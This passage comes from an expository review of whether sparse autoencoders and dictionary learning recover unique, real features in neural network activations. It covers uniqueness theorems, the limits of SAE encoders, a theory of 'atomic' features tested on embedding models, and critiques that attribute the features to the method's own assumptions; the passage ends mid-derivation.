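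Coherence pays for its convenience with pessimism. Any dictionary with $m$ columns has $\mu \ge \sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. For 20,480 directions in 1,280 dimensions, this lower limit is about 0.027, so even an ideally spread-out dictionary would have a coherence guarantee only up to 18 active directions. Low coherence does bring a practical benefit, because under the same condition on $k$ two standard algorithms provably find the code, without trying every support:

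- *Orthogonal matching pursuit* picks the column that best matches $x$, refits the coefficients of all the columns picked so far, subtracts the result from $x$, and repeats on the remainder.
- *Basis pursuit* finds, among all codes that rebuild $x$ exactly, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

The *restricted isometry property* measures how close a dictionary comes to losing uniqueness. It requires a number $\delta < 1$ such that

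$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. If this holds for all $z$ with up to $2k$ non-zero entries, the spark must exceed $2k$. The points built from two $k$-sparse codes are then also at least $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ times as far apart as the codes themselves, which limits the damage that noise can do. For pairs of the three vectors $\delta$ is 1/2, so points with one active direction keep at least 71% of the distance between their codes. For all three together, $\delta$ reaches 1 and the guarantee disappears.

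Random dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry with high probability if $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. With $m = 20{,}480$ directions and $k = 32$ of them active, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 207. This is well below $d = 1{,}280$, but whether 1,280 dimensions are enough depends on the constant. Dictionaries in trained networks may not resemble random ones.

### Recovering the dictionary from the data

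Now suppose we see only the data. If each point uses exactly one of the three vectors, the points lie on three lines through the origin. Any three-column dictionary that rebuilds every point from a single column must have one column along each line. The data therefore fix the dictionary up to order, sign and scale, and we can see its directions in a scatter plot. The sources are not independent, because whenever one is active the other two are zero.

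If each point uses two of the vectors, counting non-zero coefficients can't identify the vectors. Any two non-parallel vectors can rebuild any point in the plane, so any other three non-parallel vectors would fit the points equally well, with at most two non-zero coefficients per point. The density of the points might still reveal the directions, as it did for the Laplace sources.

Each point can have more active directions when the space has more dimensions. For example, if each point in three-dimensional space uses two of three linearly independent directions, the points fill three planes that meet like the walls and floor at the corner of a room. Each pair of planes meets in a line, and the three lines are the dictionary. Similarly, in the general theorems, points with the same $k$ active directions lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and intersecting these subspaces isolates single directions.

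Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a theorem of this kind for any number of directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, restate its conditions:

1. The true dictionary and any competing dictionary both have spark greater than $2k$.
2. Every code has exactly $k$ non-zero entries.
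3. Each possible set of $k$ directions is the support of at least $k+1$ points.
4. Any $k+1$ codes with the same support span $k$ dimensions, and any $k+1$ codes with different supports span $k+1$.

Under these conditions, $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ points determine the dictionary and all the codes, up to order and scale. The binomial coefficient counts the possible supports. The fourth condition ensures that $k+1$ points lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace only if they share a support, not by coincidence.

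The first condition is impractical because nobody can check every competing dictionary. Hillar and Sommer removed the requirement on competitors. Suppose each support has $k\binom{m}{k}$ points, with coefficients in general position (so that any $k$ of the points are linearly independent). A competing dictionary of the same size has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, so at least $k$ of the points from each original support must share a support in the competitor. These $k$ points span the original subspace, so the competitor must reproduce it. By a lemma, two dictionaries with matching subspaces have matching columns. Therefore, any algorithm that rebuilds such data perfectly from $k$-sparse codes, with the right number of directions, must have found the true dictionary. If the coefficients are random, $k+1$ points on each support are enough, with probability one.

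The sources don't have to be independent. Some supports can be far more common than others, and the coefficients can be correlated, as long as each required support occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients. Comon's theorem does require independence, but it allows sources that are never zero.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which researchers multiplied patches of natural images by a random matrix that halved their size, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed patches. The dictionary's columns looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. So the codes may be right even when the dictionary looks meaningless.

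The number of supports is the main obstacle to using these theorems on language models. With 100 directions and 5 active, there are about 75 million possible supports, and $k+1$ points on each comes to about 452 million. With 20,480 directions and 32 active, there are more than $10^{100}$ supports, and no dataset will contain them all.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data need not contain every support. Their result requires each direction to be the only one common to all the supports that contain it, and every direction to appear in the same number of supports. For example, 100 directions can be arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, with each row and each column used as a support. Each direction is then the only one shared by its row and its column. These 20 supports replace the roughly 17 trillion possible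 sets of ten directions. Nested concepts violate the first requirement, because if a direction for poodles is active only alongside one for dogs, every support that contains the poodle direction also contains the dog direction.

Although the proof needs fewer supports, it still requires more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ points on each one. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough. Their conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so a dataset that does not meet them may still have a unique dictionary.

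They also cover some departures from the ideal model. If the noise is bounded and small enough, the error in the recovered dictionary grows in proportion to it. If the analyst guesses too many directions, part of the true dictionary is still recovered. In the grid example, guessing 110 directions instead of 100 would still guarantee recovery of at least 90. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose users choose the dictionary size without knowing how many sources there are.

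One of their examples shows that data can determine a dictionary without every point having a unique sparse code. The dictionary contains the five axes of a five-dimensional space and a sixth direction, $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. The six directions form a ring, in that order, and every code uses two neighbours. The data determine this dictionary even though its spark is only 4. But $v - e_1$ equals $e_3 + e_5$, so that point has two 2-sparse codes. Only knowing that $e_3$ and $e_5$ are not neighbours rules out the second code.

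### What changes with a sparse autoencoder

The theorems so far allow any procedure for finding codes, including a slow search for each data point. An SAE has to compute each code in a single encoder step, and it learns its dictionary by minimising average reconstruction error. Theorems about SAEs have to account for both restrictions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE without bias terms or a sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assume that the true sources are independent and identically distributed, each being zero with probability $S$ and positive otherwise. They prove that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error, and that the encoder then returns the right codes, if three conditions hold:

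- $S$ approaches 1.
- The SAE has at least as many hidden units as there are sources.
- No two source directions have a positive inner product.

Requiring $S$ to approach 1 is a strong condition. In the limit, nearly every input with any active sources has exactly one, so the result corresponds to $k = 1$ in the earlier theorems. With 20,480 sources and 32 active on average, $S$ is already 0.998, but nearly every input still has many active sources. The condition on inner products is also restrictive. At most $2d$ non-zero vectors in $d$ dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another, so the theorem cannot cover a dictionary with more than $2d$ directions.

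Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the hidden units and sources are equal in number. This needs an exception at $2d$ units, where a ReLU network can place its units in opposite pairs along any set of perpendicular axes, with one unit of each pair active for positive values and the other for negative ones. The network and any rotated copy of it reconstruct every vector exactly, so reconstruction error alone doesn't remove the rotational freedom. Something else has to enforce sparsity, such as a penalty or a TopK rule.

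Even with the true directions as its weights, an SAE can return the wrong code. Cui and colleagues give an example with three directions 120 degrees apart, where the encoder turns source values of $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ into $(0.3, 0, 0)$. All three sources are active there, so no sparsity theorem guarantees a unique code. But the encoder can also fail when the code is unique. If only the first of the earlier vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees is active, with coefficient 1, the data point's inner products with the three vectors are $1$, $1/2$ and $-1/2$, so a ReLU encoder built from those vectors returns $(1, 0.5, 0)$. Matching pursuit would pick $v_1$, subtract it and stop because nothing would be left.

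Changing the weights would not fix the ReLU encoder. The second unit should respond to $v_2$ and stay at or below zero for $v_1$ and $v_3$. Since $v_2 = v_1 + v_3$, its response to $v_2$ is the sum of its responses to $v_1$ and $v_3$, so it cannot be positive. A bias could turn off the unwanted unit for small coefficients, but it would fail for larger ones and would shift the values of the active units. TopK with $k = 1$ works here because it keeps only the largest response.

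TopK also has a limit when two or more directions are active. While a unit is active, its output is a linear function of the activation, plus a constant. For unit $i$ to output the correct coefficient regardless of the coefficient on direction $j$, its encoder weights must be perpendicular to direction $j$. If every pair of directions is sometimes active together, the encoder matrix $W$ must therefore satisfy $WD = I$, the $m \times m$ identity. This is impossible when $m > d$, because $WD$ has rank at most $d$. No encoder of this kind can exactly recover the coefficient of a direction that co-occurs with 1,280 linearly independent others in a 1,280-dimensional stream, even when the spark makes every code unique.

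Approximate reading may still be good enough. In a random dictionary of this size, the inner product between two directions is typically about 0.03. With 32 active directions of equal strength, the combined interference on each is about 0.16 of its coefficient. A strong feature remains detectable at this level of interference, but a weak one can be missed or replaced by a false one.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Song and co-authors on TopK autoencoders. If such an SAE is exactly sparse and has zero reconstruction error, its encoder and decoder satisfy a round-trip condition, which implies a spark above $2k$ and hence unique features. By the rank argument, an overcomplete SAE can meet this condition only on a restricted set of codes, because an encoder that returned every code with two active directions would need $WD = I$.

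Wang and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data. They drew 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and generated 100,000 points, each with 5 active directions, with some directions active much more often than others. The spark of such a dictionary is 81, far above 10, the value it must exceed for the codes to be unique. They then matched each learned direction to a true one and averaged the cosines, so a score of 1 would mean perfect recovery. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.479. A variant that ranks its features in a fixed order, trained with a special schedule, scored 0.814 on the same kind of data.

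The poor score does not contradict the uniqueness theorems. Hillar and Sommer's random construction uses 452 million points, far more than the 100,000 here, and the theorems require perfect reconstruction, which the standard SAE did not achieve. Its reconstruction error was about 3.5 times that of the ordered variant. The small sample can't fully explain the score, because the ordered variant recovered much more from the same number of points, so the standard SAE had reached a worse solution than the data allowed.

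## The view that sparse features are real units of the representation

The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes apply only if the data are sparse combinations of fixed directions. Some researchers believe that the activations of trained networks come close enough to meeting this condition for the theorems to be a good guide. Rotated coordinates can also describe the same activations, but they need many more non-zero numbers per activation. On this realist view, the sparse description exists because of how the network represents its inputs, so if an SAE finds it, the SAE's features are real units of the representation and not just a choice of coordinates.

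The view rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that each concept has its own direction in activation space and that the activation for several concepts is roughly the sum of their directions.

### From linear representations to sparse codes

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) turn this view into a three-step pipeline in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They start with identifiability theory, which is meant to show that activations are linear in the sources. They then recover the sources with compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, and check the result with interpretability scores.

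Suppose sources such as "elephant" and "pink ball" generate an image through a function $g$, and a network $f$ turns the image into an activation. Both functions are highly nonlinear. Adding the pixels of two pictures gives a blurred mixture, not a picture of both objects. On this view, $f$ undoes enough of $g$ that the combined map $f \circ g$ is linear.

Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision model. Its activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly its activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the summed activations beat a baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$), but sums of raw pixels did not ($p \approx 0.88$). Their proof relies on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and co-authors about networks that learn to classify. Under a particular model of how the data arise, if an encoder followed by a linear classifier reaches the lowest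 possible loss, then $f \circ g$ is linear.

Once the map is linear, the problem is again sparse coding. The pipeline relies on the $k\log(m/k)$ bound on the number of dimensions to recover the codes, and on the uniqueness theorems of Aharon, Hillar, Sommer and their colleagues to recover the dictionary.

The first two steps make conflicting assumptions. Reizinger's theorem assumes dense sources and as many dimensions as sources, whereas the sparse coding step requires sparse sources and is included because a network has fewer dimensions than sources. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. No theorem in the pipeline therefore establishes linearity under superposition, and the case for it rests on examples like the elephant. Klindt and colleagues also accept that an SAE's one-step encoder cannot recover codes optimally, and suggest this as a reason why SAE features vary between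 runs even though the dictionary is unique in theory.

The last step relies on human judgement because the true sources are unknown. In the word intrusion task, people see the words that most activate a feature, plus one that does not belong, and try to spot the intruder (the elephant in "one, two, three, elephant"). In a 2012 experiment that Klindt and colleagues cite, people's precision was 46% for ordinary principal directions of word vectors and 92% for sparse non-negative directions. Klindt and colleagues argue for using such scores because a mixture of two true sources should be harder to interpret than either source. If so, any change of basis other than a reordering lowers the average score.

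Even if that is right, a high score does not show that a code is the true one. A dictionary with a "pet" direction and one with separate "cat" and "dog" directions could both score well. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on real activations with either the feature directions or the activation patterns held to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. With scores this close, the last step of the pipeline can do little to distinguish a right dictionary from a wrong one.

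### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the linear representation hypothesis as a postulate and ask what would follow if it were exactly true. They postulate that there is a dictionary $A$ with $M$ directions and a code $z$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

The coefficients are non-negative, and at most $K$ of them are non-zero for any input. There must also be a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that the dictionary $A$ satisfies $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This condition is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it is enough to make $K$-sparse codes unique. Peng and colleagues call the directions and their coefficients *atoms*.

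Their uniqueness result also needs the code to be *rich*. For every set of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that activate exactly that set, with coefficients varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Theorem 1 then compares the atoms with every other well-behaved dictionary that reproduces $f$ exactly:

- No dictionary of any size describes every input with fewer than $K$ features.
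- No other dictionary of size $M$ manages with $K$ features.
- A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ features on some input.

Earlier uniqueness theorems fixed the size and sparsity of the competing set of features in advance, so the main novelty is dropping that restriction. The vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 0, 60 and 120 degrees show that the factor of two can be exact. If every point uses one of them, there are $M = 3$ features with $K = 1$ active at each point. Since $v_2 = v_1 + v_3$, we can drop $v_2$ and still rebuild every point, but points along $v_2$ then need two features instead of one.

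The theorem does not rule out another dictionary of the same size that uses slightly more features per input. Take two perpendicular atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and replace $a_1$ with $b = (a_1 - a_2)/\sqrt2$, which is 45 degrees away from it. Since $a_1 = \sqrt2\,b + a_2$, the new dictionary still reconstructs every input exactly with non-negative coefficients, but it needs one extra feature on inputs that contain $a_1$ without $a_2$. If the atoms remain well-behaved for slightly longer codes, this is a legitimate dictionary with $M$ directions and at most $K + 1$ active features. An analyst who allowed $K + 1$ features could not reject it for failing to fit. Exact reconstruction therefore picks out the atoms only when the sparsity limit is right, and nobody knows $K$ in a real network.

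Richness is also demanding. It covers all possible inputs, not just a training corpus, but nested concepts such as poodles and dogs still violate it, as they violate Garfinkle and Hillar's condition. Machine-checked proofs accompany the paper, so any doubts should be about premises like richness.

### What small dictionaries recover

Theorem 1 concerns perfect dictionaries, and no SAE is perfect. An SAE usually has fewer features than there are atoms, if atoms exist, and it learns from a limited corpus, so it might save space by learning compound features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person wants to mention a tree on its own, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" make both cases easy to describe.

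Their *recovery principle*, Theorem 2, makes this precise. It assumes that every input has exactly $K$ active atoms, that no atom nearly always accompanies another, and that the coefficients spread over their whole range. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Consider a dictionary of size $m$ whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers atom $i$, to any chosen accuracy, if

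$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Larger dictionaries have smaller tails, so they recover a longer run of the most common atoms.

The proof starts from inputs that share a set of $K$ atoms. If the learned dictionary reconstructs these inputs well, some set of $K$ learned features must span nearly the same subspace as the atoms. Different learned features could in principle reconstruct different parts of the subspace, but in a well-behaved dictionary nearby points have similar codes, so there is a region where a single set of features reconstructs every input. Intersecting the subspaces for different sets of atoms then isolates single atoms, just as two walls of a room meet in a line.

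The guarantee may cover only a small share of a large dictionary. If the $i$-th most common atom has frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows like $\sqrt m$. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, that is 64 times an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore implies that some features will persist as dictionaries grow, but it does not give the fraction.

Theorem 3 extends the principle to nested concepts, where a child atom is active only if its parent is. The result covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. For common enough families, a good dictionary contains a separate feature that tracks each of the three. But it need not have the right directions, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

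$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

The right-hand side uses the same number of features and activates them on the same inputs, but tilts the child's direction away from the parent's. With perpendicular atoms and $\lambda = 1$, the tilt is 45 degrees. So for nested concepts, even the atomic theory does not fix the child's direction, although it does fix when each feature is active.

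The theory also describes what happens when a dictionary is too small to hold every atom. Suppose that a text about a cat has activation $a_{pet} + a_{cat}$ and a text about a dog has $a_{pet} + a_{dog}$. If the dictionary has one feature for both animals, the best choice is a direction proportional to $2a_{pet} + a_{cat} + a_{dog}$, which is active for both. With two features, the best choices are $a_{pet} + a_{cat}$ and $a_{pet} + a_{dog}$, and no feature is then active for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can hold the atoms $a_{pet}$, $a_{cat}$ and $a_{dog}$ separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions *molecules*. They predict that a broad feature that disappears as an SAE grows, which is known as feature splitting, should come back in a still larger SAE.

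### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector: gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. People usually compare texts by the cosine between their vectors, which stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so this use gives no reason to prefer any axes. For each model, the team embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. The number of active features, $k$, rose with size from 32 to 128.

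To compare two SAEs, they paired features whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, using each feature at most once. They called a feature *persistent* if it had a partner in every larger SAE. The table gives the persistent share at three sizes. It also includes two controls, one with the smaller SAE retrained at $k = 128$ and one comparing two SAEs of the same size with different random seeds.

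| Features | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Persistent with $k=128$, Gemini | Persistent with $k=128$, Nemotron | Shared between seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The paper's main result is that about 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs have matches in all five larger SAEs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each larger SAE learns an unrelated set of features. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain matches at 0.7. But the share falls at 32,768 features, even though those features need matches in only two larger SAEs. Almost half the features at that size also fail to reappear when the SAE is trained with a new seed. This is compatible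 with the theory, which guarantees only the common atoms.

They next trained 16,384-feature SAEs on five different corpora. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a partner in the SAE from another corpus. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Eight of the ten pairs of corpora shared some datasets, which should help any method, though it did not help principal components much. Principal components are a weak baseline because directions with similar variances can rotate among themselves when the corpus changes slightly. Clusters of texts would have been a stronger baseline.

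To test the prediction about parents and children, the team used three labelled hierarchies: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the taxonomy of 123,495 species. For each category they picked the SAE feature that best identified it on half the data, then scored that feature on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a larger SAE offers more candidates to pick from. The improvement for broad categories is stronger evidence, because an SAE that only split its features more finely would lose the broad ones. No SAE reliably detected continents until the input included a question about which continent the city was in.

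A general feature also disappeared and returned, as predicted. In the 512-feature Gemini SAE, one feature was active on 88% to 100% of the test words in each of four groups beginning with "a", such as "ab" and "ap". In the 2,048-feature SAE, the closest matching feature was inactive on most of the words in three of those groups, which now had their own features. The 131,072-feature SAE again had a general "a" feature, active on at least 93% of the words in each group, as well as the specific features.

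But when the team set $k$ to 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features. The pet example makes this plausible, because the mixed directions describe each animal with one feature and the atoms need two. The result does not contradict Theorem 2, which covers only SAEs whose $k$ matches the true $K$. But it means that whether a general "a" feature appears depends on $k$, which the analyst chooses and has no independent way to check. This also makes the theory hard to refute, since one can attribute any missing feature to a wrong $k$ or too small a dictionary.

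The sparsity setting also affects persistence. Raising the smaller SAE's $k$ to 128 reduced the persistent share in five of the six comparisons in the table, but in most of them the larger SAEs still had a mixture of $k$ settings. The smaller and larger SAEs all had $k = 128$ only at 32,768 features, where the share fell for Gemini and rose slightly for Nemotron.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose threshold for calling two directions the same, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the 2,048-feature SAE, the direction for words beginning with "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Under the theory, this mixture is a molecule, but its cosine with the largest SAE's "ab" direction is about 0.85, so it would count as a match. Some of the persistent features may therefore be mixtures that resemble the later features they match, and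 the count alone cannot distinguish them from atoms.

### Other explanations for the same results

Dictionaries would also agree if the embeddings had some other stable structure. Texts about the same subject lie close together, and an SAE that devotes features to the densest groups of texts would find many of the same groups at every dictionary size. Common features are more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts, but any method learns common patterns more reliably than rare ones. Several features in the largest Gemini SAE look more like artifacts of the corpus than units of meaning. One responds to a boilerplate sentence about percent daily values on food labels, and another to a template for calorie breakdowns.

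Against this, Peng and colleagues found that k-means clusters, which divide the texts into a fixed number of groups, all became smaller as their number grew, while the SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added narrow ones. They caution that the size and sparsity of an SAE partly force this pattern. The pattern counts against a simple partition of the texts, but other stable structures, such as a continuous variable, could also produce it. Twelve month-related features from the Gemini SAE trace out a circle when the inputs are dates. This is equally consistent with twelve atoms that overlap in time and with a circular variable that the SAE has cut into twelve pieces.

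The training objective could also produce part of the structure. For objectives that penalise the sum of the coefficients, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the best dictionary must satisfy whatever process generated the data. In such a dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. A child feature alongside its parent would break this rule, so the optimal dictionary splits the hierarchy. In the limit of extreme width, it gives every ray of data its own feature.

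Peng and colleagues used a TopK rule and no such penalty, so the parents that return at 131,072 features do not clearly count against this account. Dorrell's limit is also far from that size, because his proof needs about $N^2/2$ features for $N$ data points, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$ for 90 million texts. The contrast is still awkward for realists, because if two reasonable measures of sparsity disagree about whether a parent should have its own feature, the data alone have not settled the matter.

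Simulations can test whether SAEs recover atoms that are known to exist. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct $k$. With one realistic spread of frequencies, 94% to 96% of features persisted, using an activation correlation of 0.8 as the threshold. On the real embeddings, a similar comparison at 4,096 features gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron, even with a looser threshold of 0.7. The gap could come from wrong sparsity settings or from a component of the embeddings that no sparse code describes. But SAEs can also miss the true directions in simulations. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance.

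A more direct test would be to train the same SAEs on artificial embeddings that have the same covariance and clusters as the real ones but no sparse code. If about 70% of the features persisted there too, persistence would be weak evidence for atoms. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* varies the sparsity, seed and matching rule on real embeddings, and its simulations all generate data from atoms, so it does not include this test.

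The largest SAEs for the two models do share some features. About 11,000 of the 131,072 have activations that correlate at 0.7 or more across models, and 27,000 do at 0.5 or more. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may use one common set of atoms, each in its own rotated space. The matched features include "trade tariffs" and "trigonometric half-angle identities", and any good embedding model has to place texts on the same topic near each other. The residual stream of a language model instead has to carry whatever helps predict the next token, and Peng and colleagues leave tests on it as a next step.

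## The view that the method's assumptions supply the axes

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary for any set of vectors, even for vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Critics of the realist view can build an argument on this fact:

1. If the data are sparse combinations of fixed directions, or mixtures of independent non-Gaussian sources, a suitable method finds the sources' directions.
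2. The method also returns directions when the data have no such sources.
3. The fact that it returned some directions is therefore no evidence that the data have sources.

On this view, the axes come from the method, and a different method would have given different ones. Anyone who treats the method's directions as the sources has therefore assumed what they wanted to establish.

For example, suppose FastICA is run on points spread evenly around a circle. The average in its update then equals $1.5w$ for every unit vector $w$. Subtracting $3w$ leaves $-1.5w$, which is $-w$ after rescaling. The algorithm therefore converges at once on the random direction it started from.

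The conclusion covers only the existence of a dictionary, so how well the dictionary fits can still be evidence. If a dictionary reconstructed every 1,280-dimensional activation exactly, using 32 features for each, the activations would lie on a finite set of 32-dimensional subspaces, unlike a Gaussian cloud. But real SAEs leave some error, and theorems that allow for error, such as Garfinkle and Hillar's, require it to be small.

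### What a reproducible dictionary rules out

Suppose the distribution of the activations is rotation-invariant and $D$ is a dictionary with the lowest possible error. For any rotation $Q$,

$$\|x - QDz\| = \|Q^\top x - Dz\|,$$

and $Q^\top x$ has the same distribution as $x$. The rotated dictionary $QD$ therefore has the same average error, provided that the encoder and biases rotate with it. So every rotation of an optimal dictionary is also optimal, and independent training runs have no reason to choose the same one. If they do agree, the data are not rotation-invariant.

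Any finite sample has accidental bumps that could lead both runs to the same axes, so the runs should use different samples. The Adam optimiser could also push both runs towards the same axes, because it treats the stored coordinates as special. Randomly rotating the data before one run, and rotating the learned dictionary back afterwards, would rule out this second explanation.

Even then, agreement between runs rules out little. A Gaussian cloud that is longer in one direction than in the others is not rotation-invariant either. Principal component analysis finds its long axis every time, so agreement on unwhitened activations could come from the covariance alone. Agreement on whitened activations would rule out a Gaussian, but it would not show that the features are sources.

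For example, suppose that an activation in the plane records one continuous variable as a point on a quarter-circle of radius one, with every angle from 0 to 90 degrees equally likely. If an analyst fits two directions and allows only one to be active at a time, the squared error is lowest at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, so every successful run finds this pair. The average squared error is only 5%, even though the data contain only one variable. With three directions, the best choices are 15, 45 and 75 degrees. Each of the first two directions is 7.5 degrees from one of these, so both would count as persistent under the cosine threshold of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues used.

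Nelson and colleagues similarly describe SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. Their conditions for reproducible features include low reconstruction error and dense sampling of the surface, but do not require sources. They also prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but uses different supports on some inputs.

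### How the encoder limits what an SAE can find

The choice of encoder adds assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE's encoder as a linear map followed by a projection onto a set of allowed codes. ReLU allows any code without negative entries, while TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries be non-zero. The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which each unit is active.

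With ReLU, a unit is active for all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The same holds for JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero. A unit can therefore be active for exactly one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, the regions where units are active are pyramids with their tips at the origin, so concepts have to differ in angle. And since TopK keeps the same number $k$ of units for every input, each concept should need about the same number of dimensions.

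They tested SAEs on data that break these assumptions. In one experiment, clusters of points in the plane represented concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had units that picked out a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the rest, with an F1 score of 1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses). When no straight line could, their best units scored at most 0.5. In another experiment, five clusters in 128 dimensions occupied subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. Each cluster's points also spread equally in all directions of its subspace, so no method could have found meaningful axes apart from the direction of the cluster's centre.

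Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose units respond to the distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. This is good evidence that a matching design helps, but weaker evidence for SpaDE in general, since clusters suit a method based on distances. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts are far apart. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. On the quarter-circle, the first kind looks for a few directions whose span contains the curve, and the second places points along it.

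Someone who already knows the geometry of the concepts can therefore choose a suitable SAE, but we can't simply infer that geometry from the SAE's features, because a different design could have produced different features.

### How dictionary size changes the features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the dictionary size instead. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small.

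To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". These gaps are not much of a problem for realists, since the atomic theory predicts that small dictionaries will miss the rarer atoms.

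The evidence about atomicity is more troubling for them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of an earlier SAE. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 meta-features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people and German, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

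They explain such compounds with an example in which every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features can describe all the inputs, with two active at a time. Nine features for combinations, such as "blue square", can describe them with one active at a time, so a penalty on active features favours the nine. Which description fits better also depends on the data. If the strengths of the colour and the shape are fixed, both descriptions are exact. If the strengths vary independently, the activations for blue squares fill a two-dimensional region, which a single direction cannot reconstruct. This is why the uniqueness theorems require varied coefficients.

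The circularity objection also applies to the meta-SAE, because it would decompose any list of directions. It explained 55% of the variance of the dictionary directions, but we can't interpret that number without knowing how well it does on directions that are not compounds. The 73% result indicates that the decompositions track meaning, but it doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" out of "science" and "German", since related concepts could have overlapping directions for other reasons.

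### When training misses real sources

The argument so far grants that the method finds the sources if they exist. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, question this too. Like Cui and colleagues, they assume independent sources so sparse that an active source is nearly always alone. The reconstruction error then depends almost entirely on how well the SAE rebuilds each source direction $w_i$ on its own. It is zero, to a good approximation, exactly when

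$$w_i = D\,\sigma(Ww_i) \quad \text{for every source } i.$$

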